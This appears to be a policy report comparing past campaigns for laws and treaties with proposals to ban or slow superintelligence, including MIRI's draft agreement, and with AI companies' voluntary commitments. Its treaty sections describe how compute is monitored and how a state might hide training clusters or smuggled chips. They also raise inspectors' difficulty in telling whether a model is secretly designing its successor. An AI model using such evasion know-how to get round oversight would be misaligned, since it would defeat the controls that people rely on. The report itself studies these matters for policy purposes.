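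More than 200 MPs signed within seven weeks, but the next 100 took about ten months. The total reached 380 by September 2006 and 412 by November, 64 per cent of the Commons and a majority of every party. By then about 130,000 people had asked their MP to support the campaign, or about 200 per constituency. Campaigners thought that 200 postcards were usually enough to win an MP's signature, but they hadn't tested this with a randomised trial. Many of the earliest signatories probably signed before they had received that many.

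Competition between the parties then led the government to accept a climate law, which the signatures had not achieved. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary at the time of the launch, had rejected a new law. In December 2005 the Conservatives elected David Cameron, who used the environment to soften his party's image. That month Gordon Brown, who hoped to be the next Labour prime minister, invited environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraged them to mobilise the public. On 1 September 2006 Cameron stood beside the director of Friends of the Earth and called for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman backed one the same day. David Miliband, who had replaced Beckett, said privately that Labour could not be "the only party not supporting this idea". Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate.

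Campaigners spent two more years strengthening the bill. UK Parliament's *Climate Change Bill* (2007) records that 260 MPs signed a second motion, although five later withdrew. Ministers eventually raised the 2050 target from a 60 to an 80 per cent cut and agreed to include aviation and shipping. They refused annual targets because one cold winter could make the government miss them. Worthington, whom Miliband had hired to help draft the bill, also thought her old employer's insistence on annual targets was a distraction. On 28 October 2008 the Commons voted 463 to 3 for the Climate Change Act.

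The Act sets five-year carbon budgets and created an independent committee to advise on them. Its main duties fall on ministers, who decide what to require of companies. An early draft by Friends of the Earth would have cut ministers' pay for repeated failure. The Act has no such penalty, but the courts can still enforce it. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's climate plans did not meet the Act's requirements, in cases that Friends of the Earth helped to bring.

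### How much of the Act the campaign caused

Carter and Childs conclude that the campaign played a critical role. Their conclusion may be somewhat generous, because Childs helped run the campaign and much of their evidence comes from interviews with people involved in it. They also cite three academic studies that support their view, but Carter co-wrote one of them.

The campaign's strongest claim to credit is that it came up with the policy. Ministers at first rejected a climate law, and Miliband was more interested in personal carbon budgets, which would have given each citizen an allowance. When the government announced its bill, he publicly credited Friends of the Earth with a big role. His adviser later said the same in private, with less reason to flatter anyone.

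The government was also under a lot of other pressure to act. Scientists' warnings were getting stronger, Britain's emissions had stopped falling, and a group of energy companies had asked for annual targets so that they could plan their investments. The Stern report on the economics of climate change, often cited as another influence, came out on 30 October 2006, more than two weeks after Miliband's announcement, so it can't explain his original decision. It may have helped get the bill into the Queen's Speech, the list of planned laws, in November.

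About 300 MPs had signed by May 2006 without changing government policy, whereas Cameron's support changed it in six weeks. Friends of the Earth can claim some credit for his support, because it had lobbied people close to him. He may also have found it easier to support a bill that most MPs already backed. Without the campaign, the parties would probably still have competed over climate policy, but perhaps not over a law with binding budgets.

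The campaign was less successful abroad. From 2008 its sister groups lobbied for similar laws in seven European countries, just before the financial crisis made climate change a lower priority. Pressure on individual MPs worked less well where voters choose between party lists. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups backed a draft law, but the government dropped it before the 2010 election amid opposition from the fossil fuel industry. Several other countries passed climate laws between 2011 and 2017, although Carter and Childs don't claim that local campaigns caused them.

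The agreement between British parties has since broken down. A recent early day motion in Parliament condemns the Conservatives, who are again in opposition, for proposing to scrap the Act. A later Parliament can repeal any statute, even one that passed almost unanimously.

### How campaigners got a landmine treaty

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992, when six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, united against antipersonnel mines. These mines explode when someone steps on or touches them, often years after a war. Doctors and mine-clearance workers could describe injuries they had seen, and survivors spoke for themselves at conferences.

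National legislatures acted against antipersonnel mines before a treaty banned them. In 1992 Senator Patrick Leahy got the US Congress to suspend exports of the mines, and in 1995 Belgium's parliament passed the first national ban. These laws showed that a country could give up mines without waiting for its rivals. They also gave the governments that had acted a reason to want others to follow.

The obvious place to negotiate a treaty on mines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. In a review in 1995 and 1996, they tightened the limits on mines but did not ban them.

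In October 1996, Canada hosted sympathetic governments in Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back within 14 months to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel landmines. Austria drafted the text, and campaigners worked with a core group of governments that included Norway and South Africa. At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and left when it didn't get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

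Once negotiations left the consensus forum, reluctant governments could no longer weaken the text for everyone, though they could still refuse to join. Most of those that joined could do without the weapon. A 1996 study published by the International Committee of the Red Cross and endorsed by officers from several countries found that antipersonnel mines had limited military value. The treaty also let armies keep anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier sets off by hand.

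### What the treaty changed, and why five states left

The clearest evidence of the treaty's effect is the fall in the supply of mines. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made mines, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 15 that still do or keep the option to. The United States never joined, but for decades after 1992 it exported no mines and used almost none.

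Casualties are harder to interpret. Recorded deaths and injuries fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013, but have since risen. According to Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025), monitors recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year. The 2025 total was 6,929, above the average for the treaty's lifetime. The count also includes casualties from other explosives left behind by war and from improvised mines laid by armed groups that have not signed any agreement.

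Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* gives 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025, together just over half the world total. Neither country has joined the treaty. This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it may seem, because governments that expected to need mines were more likely to stay out, and both countries have had civil wars. The treaty very likely saved lives by removing mines that armies would otherwise have laid, but we can't tell how many from the casualty figures alone, because nobody knows how many people would have been hurt without it.

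The Mine Ban Treaty's first withdrawals came in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All are close to Russia, which never joined and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine. A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the country is then at war, so a government that fears invasion has to give notice at least six months ahead. Ukraine was already at war and too late to withdraw. It announced a suspension instead, which the treaty doesn't allow, and has since made mines with 3D printers and dropped them from drones.

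With Lebanon joining, the landmine ban treaty still has 162 member states. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter as many as all the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to start making one million in 2028. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. The ban held for a quarter of a century among states that didn't expect to be invaded, and it began to fail when some of them came to expect an invasion.

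### The nuclear weapons ban treaty

Campaigners tried to repeat the Ottawa method with nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, worked with Austria, Mexico and other governments to shift the discussion from deterrence to what a nuclear explosion does to people. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN for a treaty that forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

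None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it since. No member of NATO, whose defence plans depend on American nuclear weapons, has joined either. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, partly because a citizens' petition had led the Dutch parliament to press for it. Campaigners hadn't changed the government's defence policy, however, and the Dutch delegation cast the only vote against the treaty.

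ICAN also asks members of parliament to pledge to work for their country to join the treaty, and more than 1,000 have done so. This can achieve little even when a supporter becomes prime minister, as happened in Australia. In 2018 Anthony Albanese moved the motion that committed the Australian Labor Party to joining the treaty once in government, subject to some conditions. He became prime minister in 2022 and served a full term without signing it. Unlike a backbencher, a prime minister who supports disarmament has to answer for the country's alliance with the United States.

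Supporters say the treaty makes nuclear weapons less respectable and discourages banks from financing them. That may matter over decades, but so far the treaty has not led any government to give up a warhead.

### What the autonomous weapons conference decided

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, began in 2013. It opposes weapons that can select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, whoever switches on such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

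Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be binding. That left the decision to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to negotiate a binding protocol within one year.

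Member states agreed only to "elaborate" an agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028, and the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates dropped the word "negotiate" after some governments objected. The conference neither adopted a treaty nor committed anyone to negotiating one. It also kept the consensus rule, so any of the CCW's 128 members can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

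Most governments wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they are more than three-quarters of its members, enough to adopt a treaty under the voting rule used in Oslo. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, and Russia's procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

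The military powers differed in their approaches. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, says diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but described the Americans as looking for wording that everyone could accept. China said it supported a new protocol or was open to one. The summary is less clear about Britain, France and Germany, because it lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement but also says that European and NATO states were open to a protocol.

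Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, and a binding agreement is still possible. But the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026. Brazil was one of seven countries that proposed starting negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

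Some campaigners now want to leave the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere. One option is the UN General Assembly, which can make decisions by vote. In October, 163 states supported a resolution there calling for negotiations. A treaty written that way would probably be stronger, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join. It might resemble the nuclear treaty more than the landmine one.

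### What separated the successes from the failures

Five conditions help to explain these results.

| Condition | Climate Change Act | Landmine treaty | Nuclear ban treaty | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Few in Britain at the time | Thousands every year | Survivors of 1945 and of nuclear tests | Some, but often hard to link to autonomy |
| Cheap substitutes | Some, such as gas for coal | Yes, for most armies | None that nuclear states accept | Remote-controlled drones, which are easier to jam |
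| Willing governments | Yes, once the parties competed | Canada, Austria, Norway and others | Many, none nuclear-armed | About 100 |
| Verifiability | Good: yearly emissions figures | Weak: states report on themselves | Fairly good for materials, harder for warheads | Poor |
| Holders of the technology took part | Yes, within Britain | Many, but not the US, Russia or China | None | Yes, but several opposed binding rules |

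Visible victims helped the landmine campaign, but they aren't enough to win a ban. The survivors of Hiroshima are among the best-known victims of any weapon, yet nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons. Visible victims may not be necessary either. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Armies lost little by agreeing because they had other ways to disable an enemy.

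Verifiability doesn't neatly explain the different outcomes either. The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate, and campaigners do much of the monitoring. Members could accept that because a few hidden mines would not decide a war. Secret nuclear weapons might, so a government would want much better inspections before giving up its own. Autonomous weapons may be the hardest to check, since a software update could turn a remote-controlled drone into one that chooses its own targets.

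Every campaign needed willing governments, and Canada's help was probably decisive. But about 100 willing governments couldn't get a treaty on autonomous weapons through a forum where any single government could block it.

The two remaining conditions are the availability of substitutes and the participation of the countries that have the technology. They are closely connected, because a government joins more readily when it can do without the weapon. Four cases are too few to prove which condition matters most, but how much a country would lose by giving something up fits the results best. It also explains the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, since mines became more valuable to Finland and Poland after Russia invaded Ukraine.

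### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI has few visible victims so far. The July 2026 breach alarmed lawmakers but didn't injure anyone, and the harm that campaigners fear most would leave survivors no time to campaign. AI campaigners therefore have to rely on forecasts and smaller incidents, as climate campaigners once did.

Substitutes exist for some purposes, such as the specialised systems that ControlAI's British statement praises, but the leading companies have built their plans around general ones. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage will see no substitute for it, just as nuclear states see none for their warheads.

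No government with leading AI developers has yet taken on Canada's role. Britain refused to back a ban in September, and the US president dismisses the danger. Verification is more promising, at least while frontier AI depends on huge data centres, which Lord Goldsmith said governments could monitor.

American and Chinese participation matters most, because a ban without both countries would not cover much of the world's frontier development. According to Antena 3, the US delegation in Geneva said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. Such a discussion is a better sign than the nuclear-armed states' boycott in 2017, but the United States still resisted a binding treaty. On present evidence, a campaign to ban superintelligence faces conditions more like those of the two weak cases than those of the landmine treaty.

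### Why the comparisons may mislead

The landmine treaty succeeded with about 82 per cent of the world's states as members, because each state that stops laying mines makes its own fields safer, whatever Russia does. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, a single project could endanger everyone. A treaty with the same coverage that left out the United States and China would then remove very little of the danger, and might give the lead to developers with fewer scruples. On this argument, an AI campaign could repeat everything that worked for the landmine campaign and still fail.

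The Big Ask took three and a half years and the landmine campaign about five. Campaigns that long are a bigger problem for AI rules, because AI can become much more capable in that time, while carbon dioxide and landmines changed little. The autonomous weapons campaign began when such weapons were mostly hypothetical, and some armies have since reportedly used them.

The comparisons can also make an AI treaty look harder than it is. An AI treaty might need fewer members than a landmine treaty, which needed dozens of governments to achieve much, because only a few countries can build frontier AI. If it could check that its rivals had stopped too, a government that accepted ControlAI's view of superintelligence would also lose nothing useful by giving it up, unlike an army that gives up mines and loses a weapon that works.

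Persuading leaders in Washington and Beijing would then matter far more than collecting signatures from a hundred smaller countries. The closest precedent may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors in. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty prohibited.

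## The campaign for an international agreement on superintelligence

Only governments can negotiate a treaty, and the US and Chinese governments matter most for one on superintelligence. ControlAI still concentrates on national legislators because it wants countries to adopt its rules at home before they press for a treaty.

### What legislators can do about a treaty

Legislators can pass a nonbinding resolution urging their government to negotiate, which puts the request on record. They can press ministers, as Lord Hunt did when he asked about a moratorium. ControlAI's draft bill would go further and require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban. Legislators can also attach conditions to public money and approve or block the finished treaty.

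In 1992 the US Congress used its control of spending to press for a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. It attached a nine-month halt on US tests to an energy spending bill and required the president to report on plans for a ban. Governments agreed a test ban treaty in 1996, but three years later the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In Britain, ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it.

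Some lawmakers have already asked for a treaty. ControlAI's Canadian statement asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime prohibiting superintelligence. The statement's supporters include several Conservative MPs, seven senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of his party's MPs. The British lawmakers who wrote to Andy Burnham in September wanted him to build a "coalition of the willing", as Stan reports. Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, argues for the same approach in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He thinks Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other states.

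This strategy would be hard to use in China. The Chinese legislature approves treaties, but it doesn't defy the Communist Party's leaders, so a foreign campaign would gain little by winning over individual members. Briefings might persuade Western governments to propose a ban, but China's leaders would have to accept it for their own reasons.

### Proposals for a ban, red lines or a slowdown

ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposes limiting the computing power anyone could use to train a model. ControlAI's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries would first adopt measures strong enough to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep those measures in place despite rivalry between governments. Finally, researchers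 would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asks for less. On their website, *red lines*, the organisers urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line could restrict what AI systems do or what people do with them, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The organisers left the choice of limits to governments, but their suggestions in *Global call for AI red lines* include bans on AI systems that copy themselves and on the use of AI in nuclear warfare. A government could accept both bans and still let companies build superintelligence. The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement, since Burnham is aiming for November 2027.

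Other proposals would let development continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring strict oversight of any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies would take perhaps a decade to approach superintelligence instead of a year.

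### What the MIRI draft would ban

The most detailed proposal, by researchers at MIRI, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has 15 articles, with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is as hard to test safely as the one in ControlAI's British bill, so the draft limits how many arithmetic operations developers may use in training. It treats anyone who exceeds these limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

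| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the work on site, and developers must hand over the code and give access to the data |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ on further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The main limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill and a hundredth of California's. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger projects in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

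A limit on computing power would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same result with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. Suppose a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, tried to match GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations on outside estimates. Such a cluster needs about 11.7 days for 10²⁴ operations, so the job would take

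20 × 11.7 ≈ 234 days.

After three more years of research, it would take one twenty-seventh as many operations, and the cluster could finish in under nine days.

The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training across scattered sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make the ban last.

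### How inspectors would find and watch the chips

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. An appendix gives a timetable for finding all the clusters.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for monitoring |
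|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines are sensible because they start with the clusters that could break the limit fastest, which are also the easiest to find. But the article on chips gives states only 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, so negotiators would have to decide which deadline applied.

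New chips would be easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taiwan probably couldn't sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

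Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work that operators declared. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one, so slow cables between chips would allow ordinary use while preventing large-scale training. Chips that could securely report their own activity might take two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would need regular access to the buildings.

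The draft's weakest part is its rule for inspecting suspicious sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and the draft doesn't suspend the vote of a member under suspicion, so either country could block an inspection of its own secret data centre. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, and members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers. But a real treaty would need to close this gap, because the two countries would suspect each other more than anyone else.

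### What happens to a state that stays out

Members would normally not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement, though those states could still rent monitored chips over the internet. Membership would therefore bring a practical benefit, at least for countries that can't make their own chips.

If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. In an emergency, they could do so without trying sanctions first. An attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, stop once the threat had ended and take no territory. Other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The council would review each attack, but because it decides by consensus, it would probably be unable to condemn an attack by the United States or China.

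A member that gave notice would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, so a promise to disarm before leaving may be unreliable. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could instead install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

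### The Council of Europe's binding convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. States that ratify it must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties or take other suitable measures.

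The convention exempts much of what worries AI campaigners. It doesn't cover national defence, and states needn't apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore do much of the work of building superintelligence before the convention applied. States must report on how they carry out their duties, but no international inspector checks on AI developers.

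The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, too few had ratified it. Signing alone doesn't bind a state to carry it out.

### The US–China dialogue and the Manchester Compact

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day used the milder name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue is a treaty, and neither obliges the two countries to limit their AI development.

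The talks could still lead to limits. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders and shared information about AI. The second stage includes secure channels between officials, confidential annual reports on powerful systems, and advance notice of large training projects. Limits on training come only after that. On this path, the September agreement would provide part of the second stage.

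Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The G20 includes the United States and China. The compact would include the four guardrails he described to MPs, under the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The AI Security Institute will propose international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

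The government hasn't said whether the compact would be legally binding. It probably wouldn't be, because G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which need everyone's agreement and create no legal duties. Burnham also warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, but none of his guardrails explicitly forbids it. Campaigners could argue that his principle already rules out superintelligence, since they believe nobody could control it, but a government that disagreed could agree to the same wording and continue developing superintelligence.

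### When a ban is stable

A ban also has to hold when countries are tempted to break it. Lord Browne writes that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Whether that is enough to make states comply depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is and whether they trust each other.

Suppose two rival states can each stop or build. If both stop, each scores 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10, unless there is a catastrophe, which costs each of them 100. If both build, they are equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel out on average, but the risk of catastrophe remains. If that risk is 5 per cent, a state that builds alone can expect

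0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

State A's expected score comes first in each cell.

| 5% risk of catastrophe | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| A builds | 4.5, −14.5 | −5, −5 |

When two countries are deciding whether to build superintelligence, each does better by building it, regardless of what the other does. So both build it and end up worse off than if they had both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A ban without penalties would be unstable because each country would still do better by breaking it.

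| 20% risk of catastrophe | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| A builds | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

At this higher risk, a state that expects its rival to stop should stop too, because stopping yields 0 and building yields −12. The ban is stable as long as both sides trust it. But if A expects B to build, A loses less if it also builds. Two governments that agreed with Browne could therefore still race each other out of mistrust. With these numbers, building alone stops being attractive once the risk exceeds about 9 per cent.

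Verification helps in both cases. At a 20 per cent risk, it reassures each side, and A should keep to the ban unless it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that B is secretly building. At a 10 per cent risk, a figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept, A should abandon the ban if it sees even a 10 per cent chance that B is cheating, so inspectors would have to be very convincing.

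At a 5 per cent risk, reassurance isn't enough, so cheating has to carry a penalty. Suppose that inspectors detect a secret project with probability *d*, stop it and impose sanctions that cost the cheat 5. Cheating then has an expected score of

4.5 × (1 − *d*) − 5 × *d*,

which falls below zero when *d* is more than about 47 per cent. Without sanctions, a state would lose nothing by trying.

The scores are invented, and several countries could eventually build frontier AI, but the example shows why campaigners put so much effort into persuasion. Inspectors can reassure a government that its rival is complying with a ban, but they can't convince it that superintelligence is dangerous. Trump has called the danger a hoax, and a leader who puts the risk near zero would see a ban mainly as a sacrifice.

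### Whether a state could cheat undetected

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so many chips may be missing from official records. Running 100,000 of them together would take about 70 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. A state could scatter the chips among small sites, but current training methods work poorly over slow connections.

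Progress in AI may be a bigger problem for inspectors. The draft would let companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much. By November 2026, after talking to the AI Security Institute and the heads of leading laboratories, Burnham thought that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. Inspectors might then have to tell whether a model that appeared to be writing ordinary software was designing its successor. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks could become impossible if governments wait too long. Their judgement that the plan was technically sufficient applied to the AI of 2025 and is already out of date.

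### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A government could abuse the chip registers and the monitoring of researchers. The draft would also let the United States and China amend the agreement without any other member's consent. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because a company that built and controlled a superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive for a smaller country, which would have to accept foreign inspectors and rules it can't vote on to prevent something it may think is decades away.

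The halt could last for decades. Existing models and specialised systems would still provide many of AI's benefits, but people might miss out on treatments that more general AI could have helped to discover. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They would consider ending the halt after years of successful research on controlling AI, once experts agreed that the methods worked. Those conditions are vague, so governments could disagree for years about whether researchers had met them.

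The slowdown that Axios describes would give up fewer of these benefits, but it would be harder to supervise. Inspectors enforcing a ban would mostly need to check whether a developer had used too much computing power, while a slowdown would also require someone to judge whether each new model was safe enough to allow the next one.

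## Voluntary commitments by AI companies and what became of them

Governments could take years to agree on a treaty, and most have no law on frontier AI. Meanwhile, AI companies have made promises about how they will develop it. There are good arguments for these promises, though campaigners for binding rules tend to see them as a way to put off legislation. Companies have now had more than three years to keep them.

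### The case for voluntary standards

Companies can act sooner than legislatures. The White House announced its first voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. California's governor signed SB 53 more than two years later.

The people who build a model also know more about it than legislators do. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards once a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons. To meet that requirement, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. A legislature could hardly have demanded classifiers in 2023, when nobody knew how well they would work. Anthropic (2026) reports that it put the stronger safeguards into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

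A company can also correct its own rules quickly. Anthropic amended its framework four times between February and July 2026, twice to fix how it defines AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. By contrast, only California's legislature can correct the computing threshold in SB 53.

Voluntary standards let companies try out a practice before it becomes law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks and traces the laws in California and New York partly to them. Legislators could require frameworks knowing that companies were able to write them. But a law modelled on what companies already do may not require much more of them.

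### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple signed in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

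*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect employees who might steal its models. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only documents the companies had published. They disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, and the whole team then settled those.

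The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 64% | 0 |
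| Research risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 6 |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 10 |

Wang and her colleagues' summary gives a lower average for protecting weights, 17 per cent. The two figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed results but zero in the summary. Either way, most companies published no evidence of keeping this promise. It is one of the most important for safety because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

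The high score for labelling is misleading. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so the promise barely applied to them, yet they received full marks. This raised their overall scores by up to 13 percentage points.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was generous in other respects. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there.

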